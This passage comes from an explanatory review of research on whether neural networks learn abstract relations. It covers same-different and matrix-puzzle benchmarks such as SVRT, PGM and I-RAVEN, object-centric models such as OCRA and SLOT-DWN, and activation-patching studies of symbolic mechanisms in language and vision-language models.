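| The transformer has to discover the grid | Give it separate codes for row and column | If only its overall score rises, layout does not explain its preference for metamers |
| Reward may be a poor teacher | Train each network to predict all the covered tiles on half-finished boards | If it predicts tiles that only the rule determines, its architecture can learn the rule |
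| One training run may be unrepresentative | Train at least ten networks of each design from different starting weights | Differences that persist across runs are more likely to come from the design |

The prediction test would be especially useful because it measures whether an agent knows the rule separately from how well it plays. Researchers could choose boards on which the rule and the local statistics imply different colours for the same covered tile. An agent that predicts the right colour but clicks elsewhere has a problem with decisions or exploration, while one that predicts the wrong colour has not learned to apply the rule there.

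## Same–different judgements and matrix puzzles from images

In most of the tests so far, the network received each object separately or in its own grid cell. When two shapes appear somewhere in one image, the network first has to group the pixels into shapes, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean it failed to learn the rule.

Much of this research uses same–different judgements. Matthew Ricci, who has studied them in neural networks, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that they are "the simplest thing you can ask about an image" that does not depend on its features.

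### The trouble with convolutional networks

In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine convolutional networks on each of the 23 problems in the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), whose images show outlines of random closed shapes. The networks did consistently worse on problems about sameness than on problems about position, such as whether two shapes touch.

The SVRT problems also look different from one another, so the researchers built a set of images that could be used for both kinds of question. Each image contained two small patterns of random bits on a blank background. The network had to decide either whether the patterns matched or whether they were side by side rather than one above the other. It learned the position task almost immediately in every run. On the matching task, when the images were more than 60 pixels wide, more than half of the runs were still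 at chance after 20 million images.

Matching did not get harder with larger patterns, although there are far more possible large patterns than small ones. Kim and colleagues therefore suspect that the networks learned "subtraction templates", filters that subtract one region of the image from another. Each filter works for any pattern, but only for one arrangement of the two patterns being compared. A pattern 4 pixels wide can occupy 27² = 729 positions in a 30-pixel image and 177² = 31,329 in a 180-pixel image, so a larger image needs many more templates.

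They also tested the Relation Network (RN) on items that each had one of two shapes and one of six colours, leaving one of the 12 combinations out of training. For example, the RN might see cyan circles and green squares but no cyan squares. It learned to judge sameness for the training items, but on average this ability did not carry over to the missing combination, even though its colour and shape were both familiar.

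This result is now mainly of historical interest. The RN learned from only 11 kinds of item. In the later ESBN study, which used slightly more variety and separate objects, an RN judged new characters almost perfectly.

In the last experiment, the researchers separated the two bit patterns by hand and passed each one to its own copy of the convolutional network. The patterns kept their original positions, but the matching task became easy and no longer got harder with larger images. Most of the difficulty had evidently come from separating the two patterns.

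### Deeper networks and pretrained transformers

Some later convolutional networks did not need this help. In *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning*, Adeli, Ahn and Zelinsky (2023) note that deep residual networks (ResNets) exceed 99% on the basic SVRT same–different problem, while shallower networks stay at chance. The review *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* describes two other ways of achieving high scores. One team used pretrained ResNets and 400,000 training images. Another needed only 20 images because it first converted each image into a Fourier spectrum, which does most of the comparison by turning repeated patterns into peaks.

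These tests used the same kind of shape as the training. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, also tested networks on other kinds. They used four sets of images: outlines like those in SVRT, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of objects. Their best network was a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, which trains a network to match 400 million images to their captions. The researchers then trained it further on 6,400 same–different images from one set. The table shows its median accuracy over five runs on objects withheld from this further training.

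| Further training on | Outlines | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

Training on outlines transferred to everything else, but training on coloured shapes or photographs did not transfer to outlines. Further tests suggest this is because outlines can be compared only by shape, so the network has to learn to compare shapes. When the items in a pair shared colour and texture but differed in shape, the network called them "same" 89% of the time after training on coloured shapes, but only 2% of the time after training on the same shapes in plain grey.

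Without pretraining, the same transformer performed at chance on outlines. Pretraining did not fully explain the result, because a ResNet with CLIP pretraining averaged 83.9% on the other three sets after training on outlines, against 97.8% for the pretrained transformer. The transformer can compare distant parts of an image in its first layer, which may give it an advantage. Tartaglini and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lepori and colleagues, which found that such transformers compare whole objects directly, however far apart they are.

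One of the transformer's five runs on outlines transferred much worse than the others. On computer-drawn scenes of solid objects on a table, where two copies of an object could differ in rotation and lighting, the CLIP transformers still reached 80–90% without further training.

Small convolutional networks can also transfer the relation if the training method changes. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, reused the designs from the 2018 study and trained them on ten types of shape. Ordinary training left them at chance on most types. The researchers then used the same images for meta-learning, which looks for starting weights θ that minimise

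$$\sum_t L_t\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_t(\theta)\big)$$

Here L_t is the error on shape type t, and α is the size of a learning step. The network practises on a few labelled images of one type, and training then adjusts the starting weights to reduce the error after practice. Starting weights that suit only arrows give a high total error, because the network also has to do well on polygons after a little practice.

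With six convolutional layers, the network became almost perfect on the training types. When Gupta and colleagues withheld one type at a time, it scored about 95% or more on all but three types. If these tests followed the same format as training, the network first practised on four to ten labelled images of the withheld type, which made the test slightly easier than one with no practice.

### Slot attention

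Another approach is to build object-finding into the network. Slot attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, divides an image among a fixed number of vectors called slots, ideally with one object in each. A convolutional network first produces features for every location in the image. Each slot then sends out a query q, each location has a key k, and the match between them determines how much of the location goes to the slot:

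$$a_{nk} = \frac{e^{k_n\cdot q_k/\sqrt{D}}}{\sum_{j} e^{k_n\cdot q_j/\sqrt{D}}}$$

Here n is a location, k is a slot, j runs over all the slots, and D is the length of the vectors. In slot attention, the weights for each location add up to 1 across slots, so the slots compete for that location. Ordinary attention instead makes each query's weights add up to 1 across locations, so several queries could all select the same object. If there are two slots and a location scores 3 with the first and 1 with the second, the first slot gets 88% of the location's weight and the second gets 12%.

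Each slot then averages the features of its locations and updates itself, and the process repeats, typically three times. A decoder learns to rebuild the image from the slots, so the network needs no labels showing where the objects are.

### Adding relations to the slots

Slots cannot simply replace the separate pictures that CoRelNet and the ESBN received, because slots come out in random order. In CoRelNet's similarity matrix, the entry for items 1 and 3 is useful only if those items are always in the same places. Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, found that both networks did poorly on whole images even when slot attention processed the images first.

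Their own network, OCRA (Object-Centric Relational Abstraction), attaches positions to the comparisons. It derives a feature vector z and a position vector m from each slot, and for every pair of slots it computes

$$r_{kk'} = (z_kW_z\cdot z_{k'}W_z)\,W_r + m_kW_m + m_{k'}W_m$$

The dot product reduces the features of both objects to one number, and W_r turns this number back into a vector. The position terms identify which two places are being compared. A transformer then processes all the pairs. The features can influence its answer only through the dot product, but the position vectors could reveal an object's shape, so Webb and colleagues kept the position part of the calculation linear.

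Three related systems make different choices:

- **Slot-Abstractor** also starts from slots but replaces OCRA's transformer with layers of the Abstractor, so that it can apply several rules at once.
- **GAMR** (Guided Attention Model for visual Reasoning) has no slots. An LSTM moves attention from place to place and stores what it finds in a memory, and a stage similar to an RN relates the stored entries.
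- **SLOT-DWN** turns slots into bits and compares them with small look-up tables.

SLOT-DWN, from November 2026, represents each number in a slot by five bits, each showing whether the number is above a particular threshold. With thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the number 0.6 becomes 11100, and nearby numbers get similar codes. A learned table with four entries then combines a bit from the first object with the corresponding bit from the second to give a single bit. Further tables combine these results, and the network scores each possible answer by counting the 1s at the end.

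The next table comes from *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, which introduced SLOT-DWN. It shows accuracy on the four ESBN tasks, now presented as whole images, with 95 of the 100 characters withheld.

| Network | Same–different (chance 50) | RMTS (chance 50) | Distribution-of-three (chance 25) | Identity rules (chance 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.6 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 54.8 |
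| GAMR | 83.5 | 72.2 | 68.6 | 66.2 |
| Slots + RN | 77.3 | 61.6 | 52.1 | 66.0 |
| Slots + transformer | 68.5 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| OCRA | 88.0 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
| SLOT-DWN | 98.6 | 88.5 | 84.4 | 91.5 |

All the slot-based networks used the same design for finding objects, which Webb's team pretrained without the test characters. The advantage of OCRA and SLOT-DWN over the slot-based networks with an RN or a transformer therefore comes from the relational stage. As in the tests with separate objects, this advantage shrinks when training is more varied. With 50 characters withheld, the slot-based transformer scored at least 99% on RMTS, distribution-of-three and identity rules.

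### Images unlike the training set

The withheld characters in these tests still looked much like the training characters. Puebla and Bowers (2024) set a harder test in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*. They trained seven networks on SVRT outlines, then tested them on the same rule with 13 other sets of images, including filled shapes, arrows, rectangles and pairs of joined circles.

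Each of the four tasks had a chance level of 50%. In match-to-sample, the network picks the shape that is identical to a sample. In second-order same–different, it judges whether two pairs show the same relation, as in the hierarchical equality task for simple networks. The other two tasks were ordinary same–different and RMTS. The table gives average accuracy over the 13 unfamiliar sets.

| Network | Match-to-sample | Same–different | Second-order same–different | RMTS |
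|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 62.6 |
| CLIP vision-style transformer | 72.2 | 72.7 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| Recurrent vision-style transformer | 81.7 | 67.5 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| Slots + RN | 81.7 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| OCRA | 83.4 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 62.5 |
| Adeli's recurrent attention network | 86.4 | 75.9 | 60.7 | 55.5 |
| GAMR | 81.2 | 79.8 | 72.3 | 69.2 |

(Adeli, Ahn and Zelinsky also named their network OCRA, for Object-Centric Recurrent Attention, so the name needs care in this literature.)

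On match-to-sample, every network designed to isolate objects clearly beat the ResNet. The advantage shrank on same–different and mostly disappeared on the two tasks that require comparing relations. Training on nine sets of shapes instead of one clearly helped only on match-to-sample. The ResNet, the CLIP transformer and GAMR still did much worse on four unfamiliar sets than on the kinds of shapes they had trained on.

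Puebla and Bowers conclude that isolating objects helps but is not enough, because the networks' success still depended mainly on what the objects looked like. Their results seriously challenge the claim that OCRA learns abstract relations. It scored 85.3% on RMTS with new characters but 62.5% with unfamiliar kinds of shape. In the second test, however, OCRA did not reach high accuracy even on the outlines it had trained on, so part of its low score reflects incomplete learning rather than poor transfer.

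The CLIP transformer's 72.7% on same–different also looks inconsistent with the 97.8% that Tartaglini's team reported. Puebla and Bowers point out that the earlier study omitted four of the hardest sets. In some of these sets, two "different" objects are almost alike, such as rectangles that differ only in height or lines that differ only in length. A network that calls two shapes "same" when they are similar enough could do well on random outlines but fail on these sets.

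The transformer's scores fit this explanation. It did well on six of the sets and poorly on the other seven. If it had scored 100% on the first group and 50% on the second, its average would have been

$$\frac{6\times 100 + 7\times 50}{13} \approx 73\%$$

This is close to its actual average on all four tasks, so its success seems to have depended much more on the kind of shape than on the complexity of the relation. The slots with an RN show the opposite pattern, since they were almost perfect at match-to-sample with SVRT outlines but never rose above chance on second-order same–different with the same outlines.

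### Rules withheld from matrix puzzles

With puzzles like Raven's matrices, researchers can withhold a rule from training as well as an object. The best-known set for this purpose is Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), from *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018) by Barrett, Hill and colleagues. A program builds each puzzle from one or more triples of a relation, an object type and an attribute. For instance, "progression, shape, size" means the shapes grow or shrink steadily along a row.

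Barrett's team also introduced the Wild Relation Network (WReN), which applies an RN to whole panels instead of objects. It places each of the eight possible answers in the grid in turn, adds up the learned comparisons between all pairs of panels, and chooses the answer with the highest score. The table shows its accuracy under five of the eight ways of dividing puzzles between training and test. Guessing would give 12.5%.

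| Division | What is new in the test | WReN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Only the particular puzzles | 62.6 |
| Interpolation | Attribute values between those in training | 64.4 |
| Held-out pairs of triples | Combinations of familiar triples | 41.9 |
| Held-out triples | Triples such as "progression, shape, size" | 19.0 |
| Extrapolation | Attribute values outside the training range | 17.2 |

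The held-out triples are the most informative about reasoning. The network has seen progression applied to other attributes, and it has seen shapes of every size, so nothing in the test pictures should be hard to recognise. It fails because it does not apply what it learned about progression to size. Extrapolation failures are harder to interpret, because the encoder could misrepresent sizes and shades outside the training range even if the network has learned the rule. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* reports that later models with near-perfect accuracy on familiar kinds of PGM puzzle still fall almost to chance on extrapolation and on held-out attributes.

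### The flaw in RAVEN

RAVEN, a second large set of puzzles from 2019, contained a shortcut. Its designers made each of the seven wrong answers by changing one attribute of the right one. If the right answer is a large dark triangle, two wrong answers might change its size, three its shade and two its shape. Six of the eight options are then large, five are dark and six are triangles. A network can find the right answer by choosing the most common value of each attribute, without looking at the grid.

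In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2021), Hu, Ma and colleagues trained a network on just the answer options from the original RAVEN, and its accuracy came close to that of the best models of the time. A high score on the original RAVEN is therefore evidence of reasoning only if the same network fails when given the options alone.

To repair the set, Hu's team built the options in three steps. They started with the right answer and added a copy with one attribute changed. They then copied both options with a second attribute changed, and copied all four with a third changed. Four of the eight options are now large and four are small, with the same even split for shade and shape, so picking the most common values no longer identifies the right answer. This version is called I-RAVEN, for Impartial RAVEN.

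SLOT-DWN's developers ran a different control, in which they marked a random option in each distribution-of-three problem as correct. The network scored 23.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so nothing else in the set-up revealed which option they had marked. This control could not detect a flaw like RAVEN's, because choosing the answer at random also removes any pattern that links the right answer to the other options. Training the network on the original options alone, as Hu's team did, would test for such a pattern.

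### SimplifiedRPM and human performance

Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, designed SimplifiedRPM, a puzzle that can be used to test networks on whole rules withheld from training and is simple enough to compare them directly with people. The solver sees a row of three panels that follows a rule, such as "constant shape", and decides which of two other rows follows the same rule.

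The researchers trained four networks from scratch to name the rule in a row, using 35 of 40 rules. For the other five, they compared each network's internal codes for the rows and took the row whose code was closer to the sample's as the network's choice. The networks were never trained to choose between options, so they could not have learned a shortcut from the options.

The Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL) made the fewest errors on the new rules, followed by a vision-style transformer, WReN and ResNet-50. SCL applies one shared relational module to different attributes, so what it learns about "constant" for colour can also help with shape. WReN compares pairs but made more errors than the transformer, which is further evidence that comparing pairs is not enough to make a network generalise best.

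Twenty-five people then answered questions about 13 pairs of rules. Their average error rate was 27.0%, and SCL's was 26.8% on the same questions after training without either rule in the pair. People and SCL also tended to make more errors on the same pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.62. SCL's errors were even more closely related to how long people took to answer (0.90). These correlations are imprecise because there were only 13 pairs, and similar errors do not prove that people and SCL solve the puzzles in the same way. SCL also needed hundreds of thousands of labelled rows to reach the accuracy that people reached without training.

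All four networks learned the arithmetic rules in their training set more accurately than the logical rules, but several made the most errors when they had to apply arithmetic to a new attribute. Poor perception is an unlikely cause, because the networks could recognise the training rules in new rows.

Shang and colleagues could predict the error from the internal codes. The codes for all rows that follow one rule form a cloud, and confusion between two rules depends mostly on how far apart the centres of their clouds are compared with how widely each cloud spreads. They combine this with three smaller factors in a signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, and predict

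$$\text{error} = H(\text{SNR})$$

where H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. An error of 26.8% corresponds to a ratio of about 0.62. Predictions of this kind closely matched the measured errors of all four networks.

### Several rules at once

The SLOT-DWN paper also compares the model with the other object-based systems on 3 × 3 puzzles with up to three rules. The networks were trained on 5,000 puzzles with simple shapes such as triangles, then tested on similar puzzles and on puzzles with new shapes such as stars and card suits.

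| Network | One rule: familiar → new shapes | Three rules: familiar → new shapes |
|---|---|---|
| GAMR | 83.7 → 79.0 | 74.8 → 66.1 |
| SLOT-DWN | 94.4 → 83.8 | 80.3 → 70.4 |
| OCRA | 98.3 → 87.5 | 84.8 → 76.9 |
| Slot-Abstractor | 99.5 → 92.3 | 88.3 → 78.3 |

Here the two systems that compare objects with dot products did better than SLOT-DWN, which had done best on same–different and RMTS. SLOT-DWN's developers suspect that comparing only corresponding bits makes it hard for the system to combine rules about different attributes.

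The order reversed when training data were scarce, so no relational stage was best at everything. On a task that required finding the one rotated shape among three panels, SLOT-DWN scored 92.6% after 100 training examples, OCRA 56.5% and Slot-Abstractor 34.8%, which is about chance. With 1,000 examples, all three exceeded 90%.

### Separating failures of seeing from failures of reasoning

The most direct way to test whether a network's errors come from perception is to give it correct information about the objects. In the original CLEVR study, Santoro and colleagues gave one RN a list of the objects and their properties instead of the image. It scored 96.4%, against 95.5% from pixels, so perception accounted for very little of the RN's error on those questions. But when Kim's team separated the objects by hand, their convolutional network improved greatly, so its earlier failure was mainly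 perceptual.

A second method keeps the same images but changes the question. In the 2018 study, the convolutional network could locate the two patterns but not judge whether they matched, although locating them did not require it to represent them in detail. The model that combined slots with an RN could match single outlines but not compare relations between them. The outlines were equally clear in both tasks, so the relational stage or its training is the likelier cause of the failure, though the harder task also had more objects to keep apart.

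Researchers can also swap one part of a system and leave the rest alone. Webb's team did this with OCRA, again with 95 characters withheld:

| Version of OCRA | RMTS (chance 50) | Identity rules (chance 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.3 | 92.8 |
| 4 × 4 grid of image patches instead of slots | 56.6 | 84.4 |
| Slots without pretraining | 58.7 | 53.5 |
| MLP for each pair instead of the dot product | 63.6 | 76.6 |
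| Relations summed instead of passed to a transformer | 51.3 | 44.2 |

Changing either the object stage or the relational stage greatly reduced performance, so a poor version of one can make a good version of the other look useless. Pretraining matters for the comparison of architectures because the slot design found useful objects only after training on 180,000 other images.

Maps of which pixels influence an answer are weaker evidence. Puebla and Bowers found that most of the object-based networks relied on the objects and largely ignored the background, even on tasks they failed, so the networks probably had not missed the objects altogether. But a network can use the right pixels and still encode a shape too crudely to tell it from a similar one.

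Puebla and Bowers also re-examined the ESBN, which receives each object in a separate picture. When the shapes were centred, it learned same–different judgements quickly and transferred them perfectly to all 13 unfamiliar sets. When the shapes were in random positions, it could not learn the task at all. After training on centred shapes, it classified two pictures of random noise as "different" even if they differed by only one pixel. They conclude that the ESBN compares whole pictures, not objects, and that its earlier success relied on a shortcut.

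"Shortcut" is a fair description for same–different, because recognising identical pictures solves the task. It is less fair for RMTS and identity rules, because the network still has to learn how to use the comparisons.

Tests give the best evidence of a reasoning failure when every object and attribute is familiar and only the rule's application is new, as with PGM's held-out triples. When the objects are also new, researchers can check whether the network still encodes them properly. SLOT-DWN's developers trained simple classifiers to identify from the slots which attribute a puzzle's rule was about. For new shapes, the classifiers were right 99.4% of the time when the attribute was size, but only 44.7% when it was shape and 40.1% when it was rotation. At least some of SLOT-DWN's errors on shape and rotation therefore probably begin before it applies any rule.

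## Evidence from inside trained networks

Researchers look for rules inside trained networks mainly by comparing a network's internal activity across examples, or by replacing some of that activity and checking whether the answer changes. In SLOT-DWN, a puzzle's attribute could be read from the network's slots, which showed that the slots held this information but not that the network used it.

### Comparing activity and replacing it

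Representational similarity analysis records the activity of one part of a network for a set of inputs and measures how similar the activity is for each pair of inputs. Researchers then compare the resulting table with the tables they would expect if that part coded one thing or another. Take "ga ti ga", "ti ga ga", "wo fe wo" and "fe wo wo", in that order. The first and third follow ABA and the others ABB, while the first two end in "ga" and the last two in "wo". The next table gives the similarity to expect for each pair, where 1 means the same activity and 0 means unrelated activity.

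| Pair of inputs | If the part codes the rule | If the part codes the last syllable |
|---|---|---|
| "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo" | 1 | 0 |
| "ti ga ga" and "fe wo wo" | 1 | 0 |
| "ga ti ga" and "ti ga ga" | 0 | 1 |
| "wo fe wo" and "fe wo wo" | 0 | 1 |
| "ga ti ga" and "fe wo wo" | 0 | 0 |
| "ti ga ga" and "wo fe wo" | 0 | 0 |

A close match with the rule column shows that the rule can be read from the activity, but the network may never use it. Suppose two units have activity 1 for ABA and −1 for ABB, and the decision stage receives input only from the second. Similarity analysis gives the same result for both units. During an ABA problem, changing the first unit to −1 has no effect on the answer, while changing the second to −1 switches the answer to the one for ABB.

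Replacing activity in this way is called activation patching, or causal mediation analysis when the aim is to measure how much of an effect passes through each part. It supports a causal claim because the researcher changes one part and keeps the input the same, so any change in the answer must come from that part.

However, if the inserted activity comes from a problem with a different answer, it may contain that answer as well as the rule. A good experiment therefore needs two problems with different rules but the same answer.

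### The ESBN's keys

Webb and colleagues trained an ESBN on distribution-of-three with only five characters and tested it on the other 95. They compared the keys it wrote for familiar and new characters by plotting them with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most.

The keys from the first three steps, when the first row appears, formed tight clusters. The clusters for new characters overlapped those for training characters completely at steps 1 and 2 and almost completely at step 3.

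Much of this overlap follows from the design, which makes the first two keys the same for every problem. At step 3 the controller receives the first key and a confidence value for the match between the first two characters. Those characters always differ in this task, so the confidence value should vary only a little, and therefore so should the third key.

The keys the ESBN retrieved from memory are more informative. When a character from the first row appeared again, the retrieved key resembled the one stored with that character, and the retrieved keys also overlapped for training and new characters. The lookup therefore found the right entry for new characters, and the controller received much the same code for "first picture" whatever the picture showed.

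Webb and colleagues did not test whether replacing keys changed the ESBN's answer. The architecture partly compensates for the missing test, because retrieved keys and confidence values are the controller's only information about the characters. The keys must carry most of the information the controller uses for distribution-of-three, since an ESBN without confidence values learned that task just as well. Information can take many routes through a transformer, so its architecture alone does not show which routes matter.

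### Three stages in large language models

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran replacement experiments on models trained on ordinary text. Each prompt contained two complete triplets and the first two items of a third, such as "ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe". The model had to continue with "wo" after ABA examples and "fe" after ABB examples. The real prompts used random tokens (words or pieces of words), so associations between words could not help. Meta's Llama-3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, was right 95% of the time.

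Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three stages, each carried out by a different set of attention heads:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, act on the last token of each example. They find the earlier token that matches it and pass on that token's place in the example, which marks the last token as an A or a B.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They collect these codes from the examples and predict whether the next item should be an A or a B.
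3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the token that has this role in the unfinished triplet and copy it.

The first stage does nearly what the Abstractor does by design. If a head attends almost entirely to the matching token and its values encode only the tokens' places, its output is close to s₁, the code for first place, for both "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo", and close to s₂, the code for second place, for "ga ti ti". The Abstractor's designer replaces the items' values with such symbols, whereas Llama learned values that mostly behave like them by training on text. Llama's residual connections also keep the tokens themselves available, which the third stage needs to copy one.

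### The causal evidence

Yang and colleagues chose pairs of prompts with the same answer but different rules:

| Prompt | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe | ABA | wo |
| ti ga ga, na li li, fe wo | ABB | wo |
| First prompt, with the rule code from the second inserted | ABB code, ABA prompt | fe, if the code controls the answer |

If the inserted activity encoded only the answer, the model would still answer "wo". If it encoded the rule, it should push the model towards "fe", which is the wrong answer to both original prompts. The examples end in the same syllables in both prompts, so a code for the last syllable could not produce this effect.

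The researchers measured the push with the model's logits, which are the scores it gives to possible next tokens before a softmax turns them into probabilities. If f is the logit before the replacement and f* the logit after it, the causal mediation score is

$$s = (f^*_{\text{fe}} - f^*_{\text{wo}}) - (f_{\text{fe}} - f_{\text{wo}})$$

For example, if "wo" leads "fe" by 10 to 6 before the replacement and "fe" leads by 8 to 7 after it, the score is 1 − (−4) = 5. A score of 2 would also count as an effect, although "wo" would still be ahead. The score therefore measures influence even when the answer stays the same, while the flip rate measures how often the answer changes.

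Replacing activity had the predicted effect in early layers at the last token of each example and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the last two tokens of the prompt. This revealed a later stage, also at the end of the prompt.

They then removed heads, starting with the highest-scoring, and the probability of the correct answer fell quickly to zero for each of the three types. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of the model's 5,120 heads to lower the probability as much. The model therefore depends on the high-scoring heads for this task.

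The results of similarity analysis are consistent with the proposed division of labour. The next table shows how closely the heads' outputs correlated with the patterns expected for roles (A or B) and for particular tokens.

| Type of head | Correlation with roles | Correlation with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

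Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from the GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. Given ten examples, every model outside the GPT-2 family was almost perfect at the task and had all three types of head. The GPT-2 models did poorly and had few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. These results link the mechanism to success. But GPT-2 is also older and smaller than most of the others, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

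Wessel's follow-up, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, traced the same stages in three model families. The stages were already present and working when the prompt had too few examples for high accuracy. Inserting activity from prompts with a different number of examples raised accuracy on one-example prompts from 17% to 88%. Activity from the induction stage also worked when the two prompts shared no tokens, which is strong evidence that the code controlling the answer does not depend on particular tokens.

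Li and Webb found that small transformers trained from scratch on a similar task also developed symbol abstraction heads, but then used a different operation to select the answer instead of the second and third stages.

### Relational matches against object matches

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, applied both methods to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In their version of RMTS, the model sees two sample images and learns that each is, say, a "XXX". It must then choose which of two further images is also a "XXX".

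Suppose one sample shows a small, a large and a small circle, and the other shows triangles in the same size pattern. The relational match repeats the pattern with squares. The object match reuses circles and triangles from the samples but breaks the pattern. In the ESBN's version of the task, neither option contained the sample's objects. Here the object match does, and its familiar objects are a reason to choose it over the relational match.

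Each image has three objects, each in one of three colours and one of three sizes. With 3³ = 27 ways to assign the colours and 27 ways to assign the sizes, there are 27 × 27 = 729 trials. Minegishi and colleagues ran each trial twice with the options in opposite positions, so that a bias towards the letter A would cancel out. They report the relational rate, the share of trials on which the model chose the relational match. Guessing would give 50%, and a lower rate means the model chose familiar objects more often than the relational match. Neither option is strictly wrong, so the rate measures preference rather than accuracy.

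| Model | Relational rate, direct answer | Relational rate, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2 | 83.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 E2B (smallest) | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 74.3 | 97.9 |
| Gemma-4 31B (largest) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B (smallest) | 50.0 | 49.5 |
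| Qwen3.5 9B | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| InternVL3 8B | 28.9 | 51.7 |
| InternVL3 38B (largest) | 100.0 | 98.8 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since, so the rates do not describe their current best systems. The rates do show that a model can prefer familiar objects when it answers directly but still find the relation when it reasons in words. However, Qwen3.5 9B did slightly worse with step-by-step reasoning.

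Larger models generally chose the relational match more often, but the increase was not always smooth. The two smallest InternVL3 models performed at chance, the 8B model chose familiar objects more often than the relational match, and the 38B model always chose the relational match. Adding objects to each image also helped many of the models that were below the maximum score. InternVL3 14B, for example, chose the relational match 10% of the time with two objects and 83% with twenty.

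In this design, a model could find the relational match by choosing the image with only one shape, because the samples and the relational match each contain a single shape while the object match mixes shapes. Minegishi and colleagues rebuilt the object match with a single shape and retested six models, but not the weaker ones. The six models' rates changed by less than two percentage points, so this shortcut does not explain their success.

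Random noise in each object's exact colour and size reduced the relational rate, even though the object's intended category stayed the same. With the strongest noise, the rate fell from about 100% to 92% for Gemma-4 26B and from about 75% to 50% for the smaller E4B. The noise would not have affected a model that worked only with labels such as "small" and "red", as long as it still labelled the objects correctly. However, the strongest colour noise made some colours ambiguous, so part of the drop may come from errors in recognising colours rather than in reasoning.

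### Two competing circuits

Minegishi and colleagues compared the internal activity for the four images of each trial at every layer. In Qwen3.5 4B and 9B, early layers grouped images that shared objects, and later layers grouped images that shared a relation. The shift occurred about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B model. They describe this as two competing circuits, one for objects and one for relations, and argue that the stronger one determines a direct answer.

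Similarity analysis is not enough to establish this, as the smallest Qwen model shows. It grouped the images by object at every depth, so an unopposed object circuit should have led it to choose the object match, but it chose at random.

The causal evidence comes mainly from Gemma-4 26B. The researchers ran a trial in which the relational match was image A and inserted, one head at a time, outputs from a trial in which it was image B. Most heads had little effect. One head in layer 28 of 30 stood out for supporting the relational answer, and one in layer 12 for supporting the object match. In five other models, a few heads also accounted for most of the relational effect.

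The two trials in this experiment have different answers, so a head that carried only the decision "answer B" would push the model towards B just as a head for relations would. The experiment by Yang and colleagues avoided this weakness. Here, there is a serious possibility that the strongest head carries only the decision, because it is near the end of the network.

Removing heads gave a clearer picture of which answers depend on them:

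| Relational rate of Gemma-4 26B | All heads intact | Without the top relational head | Without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 100.0 | 86.7 | 50.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Accuracy on direct answers fell to chance without the three heads, while step-by-step reasoning was unaffected. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that reasoning in words reaches the relational answer through another mechanism, which they have not identified. The result also fits the simpler possibility that these heads supply the answer letter, since a model that has written out its reasoning could take the letter from its own text.

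The researchers then removed the same heads while the models worked on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. In both Gemma-4 26B and 31B, removing the three strongest relational heads lowered the share of correct cells more than removing three random heads did. Heads that only choose between A and B would not matter here, because the answers are grids.

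This suggests that the heads have a wider role, but that role may not be relational. The random heads could come from any layer, and the selected heads had unusually strong effects on the model's output, so removing the selected heads might harm many tasks. A fairer comparison would remove equally influential heads from the same layers and include a task that requires no relations. The test also covered only 66 puzzles for one model and 80 for the other.

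### How far the codes depend on content

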